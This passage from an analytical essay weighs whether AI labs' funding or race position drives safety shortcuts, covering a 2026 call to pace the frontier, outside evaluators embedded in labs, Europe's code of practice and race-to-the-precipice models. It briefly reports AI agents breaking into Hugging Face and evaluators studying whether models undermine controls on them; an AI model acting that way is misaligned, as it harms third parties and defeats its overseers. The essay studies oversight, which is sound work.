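The Federal Trade Commission had already confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed both OpenAI and Anthropic in a consumer protection investigation. CBS News reported that the commission wanted documents on safety incidents, among other things. The commission later said that people at other AI companies had received demands for testimony too.

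Independent labs have therefore faced the heaviest known legal consequences. That probably has little to do with their funding, because California sued the company whose models did the most damage. The case is more relevant to Shavell's theory that a company takes care only if it expects to pay for the harm it causes. The damage to Hugging Face was small compared with OpenAI's wealth, so even a full award of damages would hardly hurt OpenAI. A court order restricting how it trains or tests its models could cost it far more.

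### Amodei asks everyone to slow down

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must improve their models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and the Hugging Face incident had shown what a badly behaved group of agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet. He used "pacing" to mean giving companies enough time to make each model safe and outsiders enough time to check, without halting training.

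His plan had three steps:

1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators continuous access similar to an employee's. They check whether it keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast they advance without checks. Some of this needs government help, because competitors that coordinate may break the law.
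3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China, and find ways to verify them.

Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did. The other two steps depend on other people agreeing, which makes them much easier to support. Amodei wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

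*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes three responses from the same day. Musk wrote within about an hour that "Dario is right". Altman agreed in the early afternoon and promised to let in outside evaluators. In the evening, Demis Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Hassabis had handed over DeepMind's daily management a month earlier and was now its chairman, so his support committed Google to less than Altman's committed OpenAI.

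Mark Zuckerberg disagreed four days later, writing that every lab had "the responsibility and incentive" to train its models safely and could act without waiting for others, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). He cited the "significant liability" companies face. He also said that Meta had delayed Muse, an AI agent that carries out tasks for users, for several months to make it safe and secure. "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would," he added.

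Zuckerberg had a point. A lab that believes it needs more time can take it, and a public call for everyone to slow down can become an excuse for not slowing down first. But liability only weakly deters a company from risking disasters too large for it to pay for, as Shavell's theory implies, and it doesn't stop a rival from gaining customers by testing less.

Microsoft's position was in between. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed "deliberate pacing" and liked the idea of evaluators inside companies. But he didn't want a handful of labs to control the process. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, shared the aim of safe development but objected that Anthropic treats Claude too much like a person.

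Critics doubted the supporters' motives as well. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous. But he noted that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares, and questioned whether the industry should regulate itself at all. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their appeal was just an attempt to get regulation that suited them.

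### Who let the evaluators in?

Anthropic announced on 15 October, 33 days after the essay, that METR had started work inside the company. EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that the six received workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. It argued that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate.

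METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed three weeks later and examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

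That is a reasonable concern, and it would apply even to a lab without shareholders. The deletions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and readers can't tell which reason mattered more for any given one. METR had insisted on the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. Outsiders therefore know roughly what they are missing, which they usually don't when a company writes its own system card.

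OpenAI took 65 days. On 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it announced a pilot with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Their assignments are narrower than Altman's promise of employee-level access suggested:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), rules limit what they can see, but they may tell the public about those limits.
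- Transluce has six weeks on site to review OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour, as it explained in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than what Altman had offered. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of organisations and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them, but concluded that the pilot didn't meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI could still expand the pilot, but so far it has delivered less than it promised in September.

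The other companies have made a weaker promise. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page agreement that calls for outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards. Basu did not list Microsoft among the signatories. Zuckerberg had rejected a coordinated slowdown less than two weeks before the signing. He spoke in favour of audits at the event, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The two positions are compatible, because an audit doesn't require Meta to wait for other companies.

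Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI do not seem to have announced an arrangement like Anthropic's by early December 2026. giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* describes a May agreement under which those three companies let the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar agreements with the centre's predecessor in August 2024. These tests can find dangerous abilities in a nearly finished model, but evaluators inside a company can also see whether its managers ignore warnings during training.

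It is harder to tell whether anyone has slowed down. OpenAI presented a new personal assistant on 29 September, Google launched Gemini 4 Argon two days later, and Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 by November. These releases don't break a promise, since Amodei had said progress would still seem fast. But without an agreed measure of speed, a company can claim to be pacing itself whatever it releases.

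The two independent labs have started working on that problem. In November, OpenAI published figures on how well its successive models predict text, a rough measure of capability. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI president Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web. Anthropic published its own figures four days later but argued that the measure would be easy to game. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive had meanwhile proposed a law that would make evaluators compulsory and set speed limits on AI that improves itself.

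Supporting laws in public can also commit a company to little. OpenAI said in September that it favoured mandatory national safety requirements. Yet Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, accused the company of trying to weaken or defeat bills in several states that would have required outside audits, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. A company can sincerely prefer one national law to many state laws, but until Congress passes one, defeating the state bills leaves audits voluntary.

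### Signing Europe's code

The earliest of the three comparisons is also the cleanest. On 10 July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI. All of them had the same text and about three weeks to decide whether to sign it before the underlying rules took effect on 2 August.

The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models. Companies that sign it agree to keep a safety framework, assess serious risks before release, generally involve outside evaluators, and report serious incidents. Signing is voluntary, but the code helps companies follow the European Union's AI Act, which is binding. A developer that refuses to sign must show in some other way that it obeys the law.

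OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral signed the whole code, as did Google, Microsoft and Amazon, according to the Commission's list of signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, saying that other parts would harm innovation and that the copyright rules went too far. Meta didn't sign any of it. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. DeepSeek wasn't on the list.

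Google also objected, warning that the act and the code could slow down AI in Europe, but it signed the code. Two rich parent companies with similar objections made opposite choices.

Meta broke no promise by refusing to sign, and it still had to obey the act, so its refusal did not cut a safety corner. The signatures are modest evidence of caution, because signing committed a company to little beyond what the law required anyway and gave it a simpler way to show that it complied.

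### The same funding, different answers

The table compares the three responses. A dash means the company was not among the four with a test incident described above.

| Company | Test incidents, summer 2026 | Call for a slowdown, September 2026 | EU code, summer 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Independent** | | | |
| OpenAI | Disclosed on 21 July; outside investigators; several partial pauses | Supported it; limited pilot with evaluators announced in November | Signed |
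| Anthropic | Disclosed from 30 July; published its own assessment | Proposed it; evaluators on site by October | Signed |
| **Big Tech** | | | |
| Google | Confirmed in September | Hassabis supported it | Signed |
| Meta | Disclosed in early August; blamed a tester's mistake | Rejected coordination | Refused |
| Microsoft | – | Welcomed pacing, but not under a few labs' control | Signed |
| **Founder-funded** | | | |
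| xAI | – | Musk supported it | Signed the safety chapter only |

OpenAI and Anthropic took the same side each time, at least in public. Google and Meta disagreed about both the slowdown and the code, and both times Google was closer to the independent labs than to Meta. If having a rich parent company determined how a lab responds, Google and Meta should have agreed more often.

Control explains the exceptions somewhat better. Meta and xAI, the two American companies that didn't sign the whole code, each have a founder who can outvote everyone else. Those founders then gave opposite answers to Amodei. Control by one person doesn't seem to push a company in any particular direction, but it lets that person's opinions become company policy. xAI's partial signature isn't evidence of how a founder's money affects a company, because outside investors were paying most of xAI's bills in July 2025.

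The companies also differed greatly in how much they gave up. Musk's and Hassabis's posts committed their companies to nothing that anyone could check. Companies that signed the accord gave up little more, since it is voluntary and short. Anthropic accepted a real risk by letting six outsiders see its internal work, though it kept the right to censor what they publish. OpenAI gave up the most, because its pauses delayed models that it could otherwise have been training or selling.

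Meta's actions look better than its statement, while xAI's look worse than what Musk said. Zuckerberg says Meta held back an important product for months, though the company refused to call for a slowdown. Musk called for one, but SpaceX launched Grok 4.7 just over a week later.

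## Does position in the race matter more than the source of money?

Google and Meta both have rich parent companies, yet they repeatedly responded differently to the same events. A rival explanation is that a company cuts corners when it trails its competitors or fears being overtaken soon, regardless of who funds it. The testers who complained about OpenAI's rushed tests in 2025 blamed competition rather than investors.

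### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of this pressure. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI:

1. Chance gives each team a capability c between 0 and μ. The larger μ is, the more skill matters compared with taking risks.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
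3. The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down.
4. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team scores 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after any disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is the level of "enmity" between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model does not include teams' funding sources.

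Suppose e is 1 and two teams know each other's capability, which is 1.5 for the leader and 1.2 for the follower. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, its score would be 1.0, and the follower could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2. The follower would then probably cause a disaster, but it would rather have a 20% chance of success than lose, because losing is worth nothing to it. The leader therefore has to cut its safety to 0.3, so that the follower can't get ahead even with no precautions. The leader wins, and the chance of a disaster is 70%.

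In general, if Δ is the leader's advantage in capability, its safety level is:

**s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1**

Raising the lead from 0.3 to 0.8 would lower the chance of disaster to 20%. Halving e while keeping the lead at 0.3 would lower it to 40%. The table shows the average risk over all possible capabilities for e = 1 and μ = 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
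| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. A team that cuts safety causes a disaster only if it wins. In the first row, a team wins half the time against one equal rival and a fifth of the time against four, so with four rivals it has less to fear from its own carelessness. Cutting safety still improves its chances of winning by as much as it does against one rival.

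Knowledge adds to the danger because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close, can see when a risk would be worth taking. AI companies publish test scores with almost every model, so their situation is closest to the last row.

But if skill matters far more (μ = 10) and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%, because the winner is more likely to be a strong team that doesn't need to take risks.

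### What later models change

Armstrong and colleagues assume that everything depends on who finishes first. In *To regulate or not* (2019), the race lasts many rounds, and teams can either pay for safety or skip it and move faster. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) uses the same game, and teams divide the market according to their speed. Faster teams therefore earn more during the race, which is closer to how labs compete for customers.

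In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), fear of a shared catastrophe doesn't hold the racers back. A disaster hurts both sides whoever causes it, so neither side makes itself safe by letting the other go first.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises two newer models. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that splitting an industry among more companies shifts its resources towards speed, which supports the earlier result about the number of teams. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies can keep racing forever if the risk of disaster is low, but not if it is high. They also find that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain, whereas Armstrong and colleagues find such ignorance safer. Both could be right, because ignorance may help when each team decides alone, while companies that have agreed to slow down need to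 check on each other.

These models show that competition alone could make labs careless. Whether it does so in practice is a separate question.

### Google behind and Google ahead

The best test is to follow one company whose position in the race changes while its source of funding stays the same. Advertising paid for Google's AI work from 2021 to 2025. If funding determines how careful a lab is, Google's caution should have stayed about the same. If position does, Google should have been careful before any rival threatened it, careless when it fell behind, and careful again once it caught up.

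| Period | Google's position | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 to November 2022 | No rival chatbot in wide use | Held back LaMDA |
| February to March 2023 | Behind OpenAI | Launched Bard over its reviewers' objections |
| March 2025 | Near the front with Gemini 2.5 Pro | Published the model card three weeks late |
| November 2025 | Ahead on many tests with Gemini 3 Pro | Published the model card on launch day |
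| June to August 2026 | Behind, especially at writing software | Kept delaying Gemini 3.5 Pro to improve it |

The first two rows support the race explanation well. A change in funding can't explain why Google went from holding back its chatbot to overriding its own reviewers in less than four months, because its parent remained one of the most profitable companies in the world.

The later rows are less clear. Google was near the front of the race when it published a model card late, so its position doesn't explain the delay. Its better conduct in November 2025 may have had other causes, since British lawmakers had criticised it in August and California was about to make such reports compulsory.

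By then Google also had formal procedures it had lacked in 2023, including a safety framework. By early 2026 a Launch Review forum approved its model releases, according to Google (2026), whereas the reviewers who opposed Bard had no power to stop it. But rivals in very different positions were adopting safety frameworks in the same years.

When Google trailed again in 2026, it waited rather than release a weaker model. Such a release would have done little to help it catch up, so the delay is compatible with the race explanation. But the delay also shows that companies that fall behind don't always rush.

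### OpenAI's "code red"

OpenAI's funding changed little between November and December 2025, because the company had already completed the restructuring that SoftBank's payment depended on. Its position in the race changed a great deal, because Google had released Gemini 3 Pro in November and overtaken it on a number of benchmarks. If funding determines how fast a company moves, OpenAI should have carried on as before, whereas if position matters more, it should have launched its next model sooner and perhaps tested it less.

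On 1 December, Sam Altman declared a "code red". He called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and told staff to delay other projects, including AI agents and advertising, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). GPT-5.2 followed on 11 December, less than a month after GPT-5.1, which had come about three months after GPT-5.

Accounts differ on whether the code red brought the launch forward. Sun (2025) cites a report by The Verge that OpenAI had moved the launch from later in December to the 9th. Some employees reportedly asked for more time to improve the model (*OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*).

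Fidji Simo, then head of OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that the code red had helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week". Kahn (2025) pointed out in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* that customers had been trying the model for several weeks, so it must have existed before Altman's memo. OpenAI could still have brought forward the launch of a model that was nearly ready.

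OpenAI's "code red" response was also less unusual than the name suggests. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, said the company had declared code reds before to focus staff on one goal (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says*, 2025).

None of these accounts mentions a skipped safety test or gives the length of the tests. The employees who reportedly wanted more time may have been thinking only of quality. Simo said OpenAI releases models only when it is confident that staff have followed the safety protocols. The episode is fairly good evidence that a rival's success can speed up a launch, but it doesn't show that OpenAI cut corners on safety.

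The delay to advertising is better evidence of how much money mattered. OpenAI postponed advertising to keep up with Google, whereas a company worried mainly about revenue would have brought it forward. The delay was short, though, since OpenAI announced its advertising plans in January. Investors may also have had some influence, because the company agreed its next big funding round 78 days after GPT-5.2 came out and may already have been in talks.

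OpenAI's pauses after the Hugging Face break-in fit the race explanation less well, because Anthropic seemed to be ahead at the time. A serious accident can apparently matter more to a company than a rival's lead.

### Safety promises that depend on rivals

Safety frameworks offer more direct evidence, because some companies have written down how a competitor's behaviour would affect their own precautions. Their reasoning relies on marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond that of existing models.

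Suppose, using invented numbers, that one model without safeguards makes a major attack 10% likely and a second raises the likelihood to 11%. The second developer can truthfully say that its model adds only one percentage point. The first developer can now say the same, because restoring its safeguards would lower the risk only from 11% to 10%. Each developer has little reason to restore safeguards alone, although doing so together could remove nearly all the danger.

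| Company | How a rival's conduct matters | What limits the effect |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | It may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones | It must announce the change and stay more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind | It may count similar, poorly protected models as a reason to accept the risk of its own | It must judge the remaining risk acceptable |
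| Meta | A rival's release could mean that a Meta model no longer "uniquely" enables an attack | It must still reduce the risk to "moderate" before release |
| Anthropic | It promises to delay only if it clearly leads or all close rivals are safe | It keeps certain plans whatever rivals do |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the most explicit conditions for lowering safeguards in response to a rival. The company must "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done and conclude that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also share information showing that it is still more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism. One weakness is that it isn't very hard to be safer than a careless company. Another is that the framework also tells OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group to consider the risk from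 other companies' models whenever it reviews a launch, but requires an announcement only under the formal clause.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is looser. It says the extra risk from Google's own release "is likely low" if other public models are just as capable and have few safeguards. Google can therefore consider a rival's weak safeguards in an ordinary launch decision, and this clause doesn't require Google to stay safer than the rival. The rule covers misuse, such as help with weapons or hacking, but Google does not list rivals' safeguards among the considerations for models that could automate AI research.

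Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* works less directly. A model reaches the "critical" level if, for example, its release could "uniquely enable" an attack and Meta can't reduce that risk. If a rival's model is equally dangerous, Meta's model might no longer meet this test. The effect would be small, because a model at the next level down still needs safeguards before release. Although Meta is one of the world's richest companies, it also promises to protect critical models from theft only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable".

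OpenAI normally requires full safeguards and makes an exception if a rival is careless. Anthropic does almost the opposite in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), where it promises to delay only as an exception. The promise applies to highly capable models and lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", or until Anthropic has matched competitors that are all demonstrably safe. If a careless rival is close behind, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause in some cases but doesn't promise one. This resembles the formula s = Δ/e, in which a lab can be only as safe as its lead allows.

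Anthropic's previous *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had no such condition in its central promise. But the employee who led the rewrite points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that earlier versions already warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says that Anthropic's new risk reports cover both the overall danger and what its own models add to it. Anthropic could therefore warn that the industry had become too dangerous while justifying its own releases.

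Independent labs and Big Tech divisions both make safety promises that depend on what rivals do, so a shortage of cash can't be the main reason for this. Google DeepMind (2025) called security a "collective-action problem" in February 2025, more than a year before Alphabet's free cash flow turned negative. The founder-funded labs provide little evidence on this question, because xAI's framework promised so little and DeepSeek has never published one.

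Some of the similarity may come from copying. OpenAI acknowledges in its framework that Meta's framework influenced its criteria and that its reports resemble Anthropic's. A clause that allows a company to lower its safeguards also doesn't show that the company has lowered them. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer paused while careless ones carried on, had not yet arisen.

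### What employees say about competition

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading labs published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing AI progress if necessary. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" progress.

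Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,200 signatures, including those of Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. A copy of the list saved on the first day in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) contains 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. The software developer Simon Willison later put the total at 1,324 and noted that Ilya Sutskever had signed. Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, sells nothing, so his support suggests that even a lab without customers can take pressure from rivals seriously.

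About 9.8% of Anthropic's employees signed the open letter, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google, according to a rough LinkedIn-based count in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The gap between Anthropic and OpenAI, both independent labs, is much larger than the gap between OpenAI and Google. Few people from xAI seem to have signed.

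Signatories' individual comments are better evidence than the shared text because each signatory chose the words. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that competition rewards whoever is "willing to move fastest and accept the most risk". Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind described "incentives to go as fast as you can, even if there are risks". Both men described the same problem, although their employers are funded very differently.

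However, employees have reasons to blame competition. It makes their company look like a victim of circumstances, and many of them own shares whose value depends on winning. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the petition's wording, so the text isn't independent of management. O'Callahan (2026), in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, rejected such suspicions, writing that he had signed because he agreed with the statement and that the signatories he knew were sincere. Sincere employees can still misjudge what drives their company, and they may not know whether their managers set a deadline with a rival or an investor in mind.

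Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, blames the companies for the race itself. He told Axios, in *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, that they had spent years obstructing regulation that could have bound them all equally. If he is right, the labs are rushing because of competition, but they are still responsible for doing so.

### Can money and position be separated?

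Companies that are ahead also rush, which makes the race explanation hard to test. OpenAI was arguably ahead when it gave testers one week with GPT-4o in 2024. This is consistent with Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a leader with a narrow lead has to cut safety. But if a company may rush when it is behind or slightly ahead, almost any rushed launch fits the theory. The theory's clearest prediction is that a large lead makes a lab careful. Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos, a model well ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, fits that prediction, but it is only one case.

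Some trailing labs may care less about safety. The three companies with failing grades in the 2026 AI Safety Index, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, all trailed the leaders. A lab that is careless only because it is behind should become more careful as it catches up. DeepSeek came close to the front with R1 in January 2025 and still published no safety framework, which looks more like indifference than haste. Mistral explains its grade differently. It told Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, that the index penalises companies whose models customers can download and protect in their own way.

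The most serious objection is that money helps determine who leads. A lab that can't afford enough chips will probably fall behind, which will make it harder to raise money. Google could recover from its poor start in 2023 because advertising paid for years of expensive work. Race position is therefore partly a result of funding, so comparing two labs in the same position leaves out some of funding's effect on the pressure to cut safety corners.

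Funding also affects how much a company loses when it falls behind, which e measures in the model. Losing the race could ruin an independent lab with huge compute commitments, but Google would still have its search business and its shares in Anthropic. Suppose each of two teams valued the other's success at 13% of its own, roughly Google's stake in Anthropic. In the example with μ = 2, where each team knows the other's capability, the risk of disaster would fall from 42% to 37%.

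Armstrong and colleagues gave every team the same e, which measures how much a team loses if a rival wins. If e differs between teams, the follower's e limits how careful the leader can be, because the leader has to cut safety until the follower no longer finds it worthwhile to compete. With a lead of 0.3, a leader chased by a lab that faces ruin (e = 1) can maintain a safety level of only 0.3. If the follower is a division whose parent would lose half as much (e = 0.5), the leader can maintain 0.6. An independent lab's need for money could therefore make Google less careful, and comparing the two companies' safety records would not reveal this effect.
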